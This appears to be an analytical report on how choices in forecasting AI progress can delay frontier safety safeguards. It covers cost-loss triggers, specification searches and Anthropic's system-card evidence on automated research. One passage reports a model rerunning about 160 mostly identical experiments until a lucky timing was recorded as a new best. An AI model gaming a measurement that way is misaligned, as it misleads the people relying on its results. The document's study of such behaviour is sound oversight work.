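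Suppose the developer's own loss in an unprotected month would be 4 times the cost of starting safeguards a month sooner. Its trigger probability is then 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. Most victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders, and if counting their losses raises the total to 50 times the cost, the trigger probability falls to 2%. In the running example, the developer should have started 2.2 months ago if only its own losses count, and 7.7 months ago if everyone's do. The same forecast therefore gives start dates about 5.5 months apart.

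An auditor who checked only the statistics would find nothing wrong with the later date, because it differs from the earlier one only in whose losses are counted. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) makes a similar point about public policy, where the losses from an intervention may differ for the policymaker and the public.

Better forecasting narrows the gap between when the developer and the public would want safeguards to start, even if neither changes its view of the losses. With a standard deviation of 2 months, the gap shrinks to 2.8 months. If everyone knew the crossing date exactly, both would start nine months before it. The gap also shrinks for a developer that really will hold its model back, since its private loss may then be far more than 4 times the cost.

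### Alarms that go off too often

Very low trigger probabilities produce many false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the cost-loss rule to the fable. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10 lose $60 in total, while three dead sheep at $200 each cost $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. Up to 90% of his warnings would then be false, and the villagers in the story stopped responding well before that point.

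If people respond less often after false alarms, the best trigger probability is higher than C ÷ A. In one of Roulston and Smith's cases, it rises from 1% to about 30%. They suggest this could justify the British weather service's practice of issuing early warnings of severe weather only when the probability reaches 60%. Executives who have paid for several sets of safeguards before any model needed them might likewise start to ignore the forecasts or rewrite the framework.

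An enormous possible loss also makes the trigger probability too low to forecast reliably. If the loss is 10,000 times the cost of the safeguards, the trigger is 0.01%, and nobody can forecast AI progress well enough to tell 0.01% from 0.1%. The safeguards would be required almost all the time, so a framework might as well make them permanent and drop the forecast.

It may be right to require cheap safeguards permanently. For expensive ones, the comparison with the wolf overstates the waste, because the wolf may never come, while a model that doesn't cross the threshold within nine months will probably cross it later. In the running example, a 2% trigger would have the safeguards ready an average of 8.2 months before the crossing. The developer pays for those extra months, but it wastes the whole cost only if progress stops short of the threshold.

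A framework can also tie different safeguards to different thresholds. Raman and colleagues think some thresholds should trigger closer risk management instead of a halt. Anthropic's policy suggests that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding measures may make sense. Under the cost-loss rule, a measure that costs less relative to the harm it prevents should start at a lower probability.

Suppose the first three of the nine months go to design, which is cheap, and the other six to building and testing, which are expensive. If the developer completes the design early, by using a low trigger probability for it, only six months of lead time remain. A 25% trigger for building and testing is then reached in about three and a half weeks, whereas with the full nine months of lead time it would have been reached 2.2 months ago. The developer gains three months before it has to decide on the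 expensive work, though it might have to redo some of the design.

Grading also has a weakness, because the developer usually decides which measures count as cheap and what each stage must deliver. A developer could count a single meeting as the design stage, which would not shorten the lead time by three months. The framework would therefore have to specify what the developer must finish at each stage.

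### The choice that statistics leaves open

The cost-loss rule calculates a trigger probability from a judgment about how bad the losses would be, but someone has to make that judgment. Palmer and Richardson note that the loss may include human suffering, which the method still needs expressed as a number. Data can help estimate how many people a catastrophe would kill, but they can't determine how much a company should spend to avoid a small chance of those deaths.

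The rule also minimises the average loss, which makes most sense for someone who faces the same decision many times. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) considers a hazard that strikes on about one day in thirty, where protection costs a tenth of the potential loss. To minimise the average loss, a user should accept false alarms on 8% of the harmless days, but to limit losses in the worst months, the user should accept them on 23%. There is a good case for limiting the worst losses when society could suffer a disaster only once, but it rests on moral and political judgement.

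Roulston and Smith point out that yes-or-no forecasts contain hidden assumptions about the users' costs and losses, whereas probability forecasts let users decide for themselves when to act. In the running example, the developer could publish the 45% chance of a crossing within nine months. Anyone who thinks the avoidable loss is more than about 2.2 times the cost would then know that work should start today, and anyone who disagrees would have to defend a lower ratio. If the developer says only that it doesn't expect a crossing within nine months, readers can't tell whether it puts the chance at 45% or 2%.

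## Choosing one forecast among many defensible ones

A developer that forecasts when its models will cross a threshold must choose a curve, a fitting window, a measure and a set of reference models, and it can try many combinations before it publishes one. Economists call this a specification search when the results influence which combination the analyst reports. Such a search can lead honest, competent people to a wrong answer even if their arithmetic is correct.

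### What economists and psychologists found

In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) wrote that his fellow economists fitted many statistical models, perhaps thousands, and reported the one or few they liked. He thought they often meant well. But the usual formulas for a margin of error assume that the analyst chose the model before seeing the data, so readers will misinterpret a margin published after such a search.

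Leamer's example was whether executions deter murder. An ordinary regression on murder rates in 44 US states in 1950 suggested that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. He then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables belonged in the model, and worked out the highest and lowest estimates each could reach by manipulating the variables they considered doubtful. A researcher who blamed murder on poverty could get anything from 26 murders prevented per execution to 12 caused. Only two of the five would always find that executions deter murder. Leamer decided the data were too fragile to support any conclusion.

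In *False-Positive Psychology*, the psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) later measured how much trying a few different analyses distorts results. They simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect, so a standard significance test should have given a significant result 5% of the time. They then allowed a few ordinary freedoms in how each experiment was run and analyzed, and counted how often at least one analysis came out significant.

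| What the researcher may choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group after a failed test | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three groups to compare | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

The last figure is more than twice the 26.5% it would be if the four increases added up, because the researcher can combine each option with every version of the others.

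Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment and reported that students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who listened to an instrumental track. Every number they reported was true, but they left out that they had checked the results after about every ten participants, dropped a third song, and picked the age of each student's father as a control from about ten other questions. Without that control, the difference was not significant.

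Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that even a single analysis can mislead if the analyst would have analyzed different data differently. They discuss a study which found that women were three times more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. The researchers said they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believed them. But a pattern in only pink or only red would also have fitted the hypothesis. The study compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle, which it counted as fertile, with all other days, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Each choice looked natural to the researchers who made it because they saw only one set of data.

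Forecasts of AI progress have forks of this kind. Suppose that when a new model scores far above the trend, a careful analyst wonders whether it saw the public test tasks in training, and excludes those tasks. When a model scores below the trend, the analyst doesn't consider this and keeps them. The analyst runs only one analysis each time, and it is a sensible one. But if excluding the public tasks lowers the time horizon by 40%, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6, and the analyst does it for half of all new models, the forecasts in the running example will be 1.3 months later on average than if the analyst always kept the tasks.

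Honest analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. All the teams received the same data on 146,028 pairs of players and referees. They read each other's plans and could revise their work. In the median analysis, the odds of a red card were 1.31 times as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest-skinned, but estimates of this ratio ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

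Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the spread, so a wide range of forecasts isn't evidence that anyone is biased. Ratings of each analysis by other analysts didn't explain it either. An auditor who finds a developer's forecast competent therefore learns little about whether an equally competent forecast would have given a much earlier date.

### What a search does to a date

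Suppose a developer has k equally good specifications, whose predicted dates are independent draws from the same normal distribution. If the developer reports the latest date, the expected delay relative to the mean depends only on k and the standard deviation. The last column assumes a standard deviation of 3 months.

| Specifications tried | Latest date, in standard deviations above the average | Average delay |
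|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 months |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 months |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 months |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 months |

Trying five forecasts produces nearly half the delay of trying a hundred, so a developer can get a usefully late date without a large or deliberate search.

A forecast trigger also has a yes-or-no result, much like a significance test. Suppose the average specification puts the crossing 6 months away, so a developer with a 9-month lead time should have started work 3 months ago. A specification picked at random has a 16% chance of putting the crossing more than 9 months away, which would let the developer wait. The chance that at least one specification does so is 58% with five specifications and 97% with twenty.

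Even selective double-checking makes forecasts later on average. Suppose an analyst accepts any date later than average, but redoes the analysis after an earlier one and reports the second result whatever it is. The analyst does a second analysis only half the time and never does a third, yet the reported dates are on average 0.4 standard deviations late, or 1.2 months here.

Real specifications aren't independent, because most of them rely on the same METR tasks, the same human times and many of the same models. If every pair of specifications has a correlation of ρ, the gain from searching is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75 the gain halves, and the latest of twenty forecasts is 2.8 months late instead of 5.6. Simmons and colleagues similarly note that, in their simulation, having two outcome measures gives a researcher more false positives when the measures have less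 in common. A developer therefore gains more by switching to something quite different, such as another kind of test, than by adjusting the same fit.

Correlation between specifications limits how much a developer can change the forecast by choosing among them, but it also hides errors they share. If METR's tasks are easier for AI than real work is, every forecast based on them will be too early, however closely the forecasts agree. Leamer distinguishes uncertainty that shrinks with more data from uncertainty about whether the model is right, which doesn't. He compares this to volunteers measuring the width of a coin with rulers. Four times as many volunteers would halve the calculated error, but at some point a micrometer is needed. Combining two kinds of evidence with unrelated biases halves the variance that comes from bias. For AI forecasts, evidence from outside METR's task collection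 is therefore more useful than another way of analysing the same tasks.

The calculation also assumes that nobody knows in advance whether a choice will make the date earlier or later, but for some choices the direction is well known. Requiring a higher success rate always delays the crossing, so a developer that wants a later date can choose a higher rate without running any analysis.

### Eight forecasts from three choices

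So far, the running example has changed one choice at a time. The table below combines three. The doubling time is either 3.6 months, from Kinniment and colleagues, or 7 months, from the long-run trend. The required success rate is either 50% or 80%. The time horizon is either as measured on all tasks or 40% lower, as it was for Opus 4.6 on private tasks alone.

| Doubling time | Success rate | Tasks | Crossing | Work on safeguards starts |
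|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 50% | All | in 9.5 months | in 2 weeks |
| 3.6 months | 50% | 40% lower | in 12.1 months | in 3.1 months |
| 3.6 months | 80% | All | in 21.5 months | in 12.5 months |
| 3.6 months | 80% | 40% lower | in 24.1 months | in 15.1 months |
| 7 months | 50% | All | in 18.4 months | in 9.4 months |
| 7 months | 50% | 40% lower | in 23.6 months | in 14.6 months |
| 7 months | 80% | All | in 41.7 months | in 32.7 months |
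| 7 months | 80% | 40% lower | in 46.9 months | in 37.9 months |

Depending on the forecast chosen, the same model crosses the 167-hour threshold in nine and a half months or in almost four years. METR has published figures supporting each of the three alternatives.

Taken singly, the longer doubling time adds 8.9 months, the higher success rate 12 months and the lower level 2.7 months. Adding these delays would put the crossing 33 months away, but in the last row it is 47 months away, because the number of doublings is multiplied by the time each one takes. The success rate and the level together raise the number of doublings from 2.6 to 6.7, a factor of about 2.5, and the longer doubling time raises the time per doubling by a factor of 1.9. Together, these changes make the wait almost five times as long. A reviewer who examines each choice separately, and finds each delay tolerable, will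 miss 14 months of the total.

Some of these rows are much weaker than others. The 7-month doubling time assumes a sudden slowdown, and few analysts would defend the last row as their best guess. But a developer could instead report the third row, which puts the crossing in 21.5 months, and truthfully say that half of the eight forecasts are later. Work would then start three months after the crossing in the first row.

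### Changing the method when the threshold is near

If a developer picks one of five equally good specifications before seeing any results, its forecast will be too early about as often as too late. If it waits for the results and picks the specification that gives the latest date, its forecast will be late by 1.16 standard deviations on average. A developer that revises its method as a threshold approaches already knows the old method's forecast and can easily check the new one's.

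In the running example, work on the safeguards is due to start in two weeks. Suppose that on that date the developer decides that models may have seen the public tasks in training, and excludes those tasks from the forecast. This delays the start by 2.7 months. On the new start date, the developer decides that a model is dangerous only if it succeeds reliably, and switches to an 80% success rate, which delays the start by another 12 months. Both decisions are defensible. Work now starts 15.1 months from today, more than five months after the model crosses the original threshold, and the safeguards arrive almost 15 months late.

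The same changes would do less harm if the developer made them earlier. If it changes its method two years before a crossing, work isn't due for another 15 months, so outsiders have time to object and new results may reveal a mistake. A change made on the day work is due takes effect immediately. Repeated changes also make the developer's accuracy hard to judge, because each forecast uses a different method. Banks can be similarly tempted to change methods when they reach a limit. JPMorgan adopted a new risk model in 2012 while one of its trading units was over its risk limit.

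A flat ban on late changes to a forecasting method would be a mistake, because good reasons to change a method also become more common near a threshold. METR had to add harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the best models, and a developer that kept using the old tasks would have made worse forecasts.

One sign of good faith is that a developer also makes changes to its forecasting method that bring the date forward. Judging this takes several changes, because even if each is equally likely to move the date either way, two in a row will both delay it a quarter of the time.

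Leamer suggests that analysts ask, before looking at the data, what they would do if an estimate came out with the wrong sign. If they would add a variable, they should include it from the start. An honest developer could check itself in a similar way by writing down, before it makes a forecast, what it would recheck if the forecast implied starting work on safeguards today. It would then recheck those things whatever the forecast showed.

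### How much a good fit proves

A developer's audience can see the past data and will reject a forecast that obviously doesn't fit them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study how much this protects the audience in *Using Models to Persuade*. In their theory, a persuader can't change or hide the data and can only offer an interpretation of them. The audience adopts that interpretation if it makes the observed data more probable than the audience's own interpretation does.

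The paper's main example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who assumes a constant chance of success, and initially considers every value equally likely, will give the next company a 57% chance. The entrepreneur tells the investor that things have changed and only the last three companies count, which raises the figure to 80%. Even if the investor's assumption is correct, the investor adopts the entrepreneur's story, because this record had a probability of 8.3% under the story and only 1.7% under the correct assumption. The story fits better only because the entrepreneur chose which companies to count to match the record.

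There is a limit to this. If an interpretation makes the data look unsurprising, the data can't be very informative, so the audience shouldn't change its mind much. For an audience that will consider any interpretation, Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that

highest belief a persuader can create = prior belief ÷ probability of the data under the audience's own interpretation

with a maximum of 100%. Suppose a regulator gives a 10% chance that progress will level off below the threshold, and its own view of the trend gave the observed results a 35% probability. A developer can then raise the 10% to at most 29%. If the regulator's view had given the results only a 10% probability, the developer could in principle convince it that a plateau was certain.

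For extrapolated trends, this limit is weak. AI measurements are noisy, so any particular set of results is improbable even under the correct interpretation, which makes the denominator small. In the entrepreneur's case, a record of five companies is enough for a persuader to raise the investor's estimate as high as 99%, if the investor will consider any story. Interpretations that match on past data can also produce different forecasts, as the four curves fitted to METR's data did. Some of the most important choices, such as a required success rate of 80% or a trigger probability of 90%, are decisions about which risks to accept, so past results can't rule them out.

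Testing forecasts against the data rules some out. METR's results since 2023 count heavily against a 7-month doubling time, and the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 ruled out S-curves that levelled off at five hours. But Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that additional results constrain a persuader only if they allow a single reading, and that results open to several readings give the persuader more room. Another year of disputed time horizons could therefore leave a developer freer to choose its forecast than it is now.

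A watchdog may not be able to counter a developer's forecast by publishing a rival one. In the theory, competing persuaders tend towards explanations that make everything that happened look expected, so the audience ends up believing roughly what it believed at the start. A regulator that began unworried would then stay mostly unworried, which is enough for a developer that wants to delay safeguards.

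These results assume an audience that can't think of its own interpretations and ignores that the persuader chose one after seeing the data. A regulator with good statisticians would be harder to fool, though Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main conclusions hold with a more sceptical audience. Making the persuader speak before the data arrive doesn't remove the problem. Aina extends the theory to a persuader who must supply interpretations in advance but may supply several. A developer that names three acceptable methods in advance could likewise stress whichever one suited the results.

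### Publishing the whole range

Leamer's remedy was to report how the conclusion changes with the assumptions, which he summarized as "The mapping is the message." Specification-curve analysis and the closely related multiverse analysis turn this into a procedure. In both, the analyst lists every reasonable specification, runs them all and publishes all the results.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) applies the procedure to a much-criticised study which claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. The analysis involved five decisions, such as which storms to exclude and how to score a name's femininity, and combining the reasonable options gave 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates showed more deaths, as the original study predicted,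 but only 37 of those were statistically significant. Critics had published four letters, each with a specification in which the effect disappeared, and Simonsohn and colleagues point out that nearly 1,700 such letters were possible.

The chart that gives the method its name orders all the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one. Readers can see which choices affect the result and whether a reported result is typical. If the estimates were crossing dates, readers would see that the developer had picked, say, the third-latest of 200.

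Comparing forecasts from many defensible methods now takes little work. ErnestScribbler, who tried many variations in a reanalysis of METR's data, says that AI wrote practically all the code. But a developer can just as easily make the comparison privately and choose the forecast it prefers.

Simonsohn and colleagues finish with a statistical test that doesn't carry over to forecasts. It shuffles the hurricanes' names many times to learn what the whole set of results would look like if names had no effect. A crossing date has no equivalent of "no effect", so a forecaster can find the range of dates but can't run the test. The share of specifications that give a late date is also not the probability of a late crossing, because an analyst can raise that share by adding ten slight variations on a slow trend.

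The larger difficulty is that the range of forecasts depends on who draws up the list. All the alternatives in the table of eight delay the crossing, and the median crossing is 22.5 months away. A developer could instead vary the doubling time (3.6 months or 89 days), the success rate (50% or 20%), and whether human times include failed attempts (counting them raises time horizons by up to 47%). The eight resulting crossings run from 4.5 months ago to 9.5 months from now, with a median 2 months away. Both lists include the base case, and every option on them has a serious argument behind it. A developer could therefore publish the whole first list and still give readers the wrong idea.

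Publishing the range also doesn't settle what to do. When reasonable assumptions lead to very different conclusions, Leamer suspends judgment or works harder to narrow the assumptions. An economist can suspend judgment about the death penalty without endangering anyone. But if a developer suspends judgment about whether a model will cross a threshold, work on the safeguards doesn't start, unless the framework requires the developer to prove that the model won't cross it.

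The remaining option is to narrow the range of assumptions. Economists had some success with this. *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, a later review of the field, attributes most of the progress to better research designs, such as natural experiments, and credits Leamer's method, sensitivity analysis, with a "salutary but not a revolutionary effect". Nobody can run an experiment on next year's models, so the nearest equivalent is better measurement, above all tests with tasks as long as the threshold.

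A framework can also settle some choices before anyone makes a forecast. Simonsohn and colleagues intended their method for arbitrary decisions, such as where to cut off outliers, not for substantive disagreements. The required success rate is a substantive decision because it depends on the kind of harm, so it belongs in the definition of the threshold. If the framework sets it at 50%, four of the eight forecasts in the table remain, ranging from 9.5 to 23.6 months away. Most of the remaining spread comes from the doubling time, on which there is evidence.

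## What developers have published about their own progress

The developer in the running example is invented, so to find out whether real developers choose methods that delay safeguards, we have to look at what they have published. Most publish very little. Anthropic has published the most. It releases a system card with each major model, which is a long report on the model's abilities and risks. Since April 2026, these cards have also covered whether AI is doubling the pace of AI progress.

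### What has to double

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 7, 2026) explains the company's threshold for automated research. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research causes a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, such as a doubling. Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the work that produces better AI.

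Anthropic had updated its policy that month, and it used the card to clarify how it reads the threshold. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, so a company that speeds up by hiring more people or buying more chips hasn't crossed it. The pace of progress also has to double, which is much harder than doubling each researcher's output. Both readings make sense if the danger is a feedback loop. The second mattered a great deal because Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which would have been far past a threshold of doubled productivity.

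Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since February 24, so the company already knew roughly what the model could do when it published this clarification. A developer's choices deserve the most scrutiny when it has that knowledge.

A later change in wording, by contrast, made the threshold easier to meet. In May, Anthropic quoted its policy as requiring acceleration "for reasons that likely relate to" automated research. The July version requires only that automated research be a "plausible" cause. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, still described the threshold with the word "likely".

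### The index and the slope ratio

To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic needed a score that would keep working as models mastered one benchmark after another. It adapted Epoch AI's capability index, which uses the same method from educational testing as the reanalysis of METR's data. In its usual form, the method assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Anthropic used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. The units are arbitrary, and Anthropic fixes Claude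 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points.

Anthropic then plots its own models' scores against time and keeps only those that beat every earlier model. It picks one of them as a breakpoint, fits a straight line to each side, and calculates

slope ratio = slope after the breakpoint ÷ slope before it

A ratio of 2 means that the pace has doubled. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. A post about the card, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, gives the slopes behind the lowest and highest ratios.

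| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The pace has nearly doubled with one breakpoint and more than quadrupled with the other. If the time horizon in the running example grew faster by these factors, the crossing would be 5.1 or 2.2 months away instead of 9.5, and work on the safeguards should have started about four or seven months ago.

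The two breakpoints give nearly the same slope for the earlier years, so the results differ only for recent progress, which has very few data points. After the later breakpoint, the line joins just two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came out 61 days apart. If the score for Mythos Preview were 3 points too high, the slope would be 18 points a year too high, which would add more than 1 to the ratio. An error that large is quite possible, because few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely. In June, Anthropic gave the best version of Mythos Preview 158.9 points, with a 95% range of 156.2 to 162.8.

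The ratio also depends on the release date. If Anthropic had released the same model a month later and dated it by its release, the ratio would have been 2.9 instead of 4.3.

Anthropic deserves credit for introducing the slope ratio with the model that bent the trend, when it could have reported one breakpoint or left the measure out. It also checked whether the ratio held up when it removed groups of benchmarks or models. Finally, it ran a walk-forward analysis, recalculating the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it is new.

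Anthropic published no figures from these checks, and its descriptions of the results don't quite agree. It wrote that it ran the removals to confirm the "relative stability" of the ratio, but it concluded that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with the data and method. It named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

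### Four reasons for finding the threshold uncrossed

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. None of its four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress depends on the breakpoint. The argument would have been the same with a ratio of 1.86 or 4.3, so Anthropic didn't need the lower figure.

Anthropic interviewed the staff involved and concluded that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research", with little help from the weaker models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, and also the evidence it can least support in public, because the advances are secret. It gave outside reviewers more detail, but other readers have to rely on its account.

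The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects whatever help earlier models gave in building it. If AI did cause the bend, those earlier models would be responsible, and Anthropic would have already crossed the threshold without noticing. Mythos Preview's own effect on research can't appear in the index until its successors exist, which is too late for the index to give the warning that a forecast trigger needs.

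Making researchers four times as productive speeds up progress by much less than four times, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. Anthropic estimated that the overall speed-up was less than twofold, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it had observed.

How much less depends on the elasticity, the percentage by which progress speeds up when researchers' output rises by 1%. If the elasticity is constant,

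speed-up of progress = productivity gain ^ elasticity

Anthropic didn't publish its elasticity, but if doubling the pace of progress takes a 40-fold gain in researcher productivity, the elasticity is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.75. This implies an elasticity of about 0.4, so a 5.6-fold gain would be enough to double the pace. Anthropic is far from doubling its pace under the first estimate but close under the second, and the post leaves open which is right.

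The fourfold figure is also weak. It comes from an informal, voluntary Slack poll of staff that drew 130 responses. Respondents chose from fixed options after reading an example that mentioned a gain of 1.25 times. METR later told Anthropic that it suspected staff had overestimated their gains. If the true gain was only twofold, Greenblatt's elasticity would give a speed-up of just 1.3 times, so Anthropic's conclusion could be right even if its elasticity is wrong.

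In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. When Anthropic looked into each claim, it found a real contribution that was smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had given it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had followed up only the positive claims. This creates a selection bias, because the check would have missed any important contribution that nobody noticed.

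Anthropic gave the most weight to a judgment about the other way of meeting the threshold. After using the model heavily, it thought the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The executive who oversees the policy made this judgment after talking to staff and watching how they worked. Formal tests no longer helped because the model beat the best human results on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks.

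Anthropic supported this judgment with examples of the model's failures. In one, the model had to make some code run faster. It ran about 160 more experiments, most on identical code, until it got an unusually fast measurement by luck, and recorded that as a new best. A researcher who did this would be guilty of the selective reporting that Simmons and colleagues warned about. Anthropic said it held its overall conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

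### Asking the staff

Two months earlier, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. The key question was whether modest improvements to the model's tools could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how Anthropic drew its conclusion from the answers.

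The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", and five of the 16 chose something higher. Anthropic sent direct messages to those five to clarify what they meant, but didn't follow up with the other eleven. It then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

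This is the selective double-checking described in the previous section. All five may have misread the question, but some of the other eleven may have misread it in the opposite direction, and nobody asked them. This kind of follow-up can lower the number of worrying answers but can't raise it.

The reported result wasn't quite accurate either. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, though Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR suggested saying instead that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

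METR had other complaints about the survey. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level. The key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months, which could have led people to give low answers. METR's own experiments had also made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work. The survey also had only 16 respondents. Even if they had been a random sample and had all answered "unlikely" straight away, up to a sixth of the staff could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level.

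The survey also covered only part of the danger. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously without replacing researchers, for instance by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Anthropic treated this kind of acceleration separately in its April card.

METR (2026) published the review on May 8, along with a version updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show this. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It agreed largely because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

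So in this case a competent reviewer could confirm the answer but not the reasoning. But the months of public use came after Anthropic's decision. METR also saw only summaries of the follow-up messages, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured the five. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it let METR publish it without redactions.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview in April. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. This time Anthropic didn't follow up with anyone, though it wrote that it expected the numbers to fall if it did. METR had sent Anthropic a list of objections two weeks before the system card appeared, which may have been the reason.

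In February, 5 of 16 answers were worrying before the follow-up, and in April 5 of 18 were. Anthropic's index made its largest jump on record between the two surveys. The samples are too small to prove much, but a survey whose results barely change after such a jump is unlikely to provide warning that a threshold is being crossed.

### How the method changed in later cards

Anthropic has published the index with each later card in the table. It has not published a new slope ratio.

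| Card | New model | Score | Best earlier model, same card | How Anthropic treated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | Mythos Preview, 158.3 | Not a frontier model |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | Mythos Preview, 158.9 | Frontier model |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | Mythos 5, 161.3 | Not a frontier model |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | Opus 5, 160.7 | Frontier model |

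Opus 5 got the highest score Anthropic had measured. The rule in the April card excludes only models that don't advance the frontier, so under that rule Anthropic should have included Opus 5 in the slope calculation. Anthropic left it out, noting that its score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. But in June Anthropic had included Mythos 5, even though its range overlapped widely with Mythos Preview's. By September, Anthropic was calling Opus 5 "our previous frontier".

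The inconsistency didn't help Anthropic. Opus 5 scored less than a point above Mythos 5, lower than it would have if the fast trend had continued, so counting it would probably have lowered the slope ratio. The rule seems to have been too imprecise, and a developer that wanted a particular ratio could exploit a rule like that.

Anthropic also recalculates the whole index for each card, because it keeps adding models and benchmarks. Mythos 5 had 161.3 points from 67 benchmarks in June and 159.5 points from 97 in September. The difference equals about six weeks of progress at the pace before Mythos Preview. In the September card, Mythos 5.1 scores 1.3 points higher than Opus 5. Comparing its 162.0 points in that card with the 162.1 that Opus 5 had in July would wrongly suggest that it is slightly weaker. Anthropic warns that the numbers shift and says the shifts are well within its error bars.

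The set of benchmarks can vary even more. In May, Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, down from 25 at earlier launches, and ran no new survey. It reasoned that its earlier conclusion still held because the model was weaker than Mythos Preview. This is sensible if the ranking is right, but it makes the earlier conclusion more important, and Anthropic had reached that conclusion with less confidence than any before it.

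### A jump or a faster trend

By June, Anthropic had a new explanation for the bend. It argued that if Mythos Preview had started a feedback loop, Mythos 5 should have been even further above the old trend than Mythos Preview was. Instead, Mythos 5 was above the trend by about the same amount, as if the old line had shifted upward. In September, Anthropic described the jump as a one-time event that had not permanently sped up progress.

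Whether this is right affects how to read the slope ratio. A ratio of 4.3 over two months means 8.6 months of progress at the old pace, which is where *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gets its title. Mythos Preview therefore arrived about 6.6 months ahead of the old trend. If progress then returned to its old pace, a line drawn from Opus 4.6 to the newest model would give

slope ratio after t months = 1 + 6.6 ÷ t

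After a single jump, the ratio is 4.3 at two months, 2 at 6.6 months and 1.55 at a year. If the pace really has doubled, the ratio stays at two or above. A developer measuring in the first few months therefore can't tell a single jump from a lasting change, but it can if it waits to see whether the ratio falls below two.

The scores since April support Anthropic's explanation. Comparing scores from the same card, Mythos 5 gained 2.4 points on Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.1 gained 2.5 on Mythos 5. The total is 4.9 points in just under five months. The old pace would have produced 6.3 points, and a doubled pace 12.6. The error bars are several points wide, so the June result alone could not rule out a doubling. By September, the total gain was far enough below the doubled pace that a lasting doubling on this index looked unlikely.

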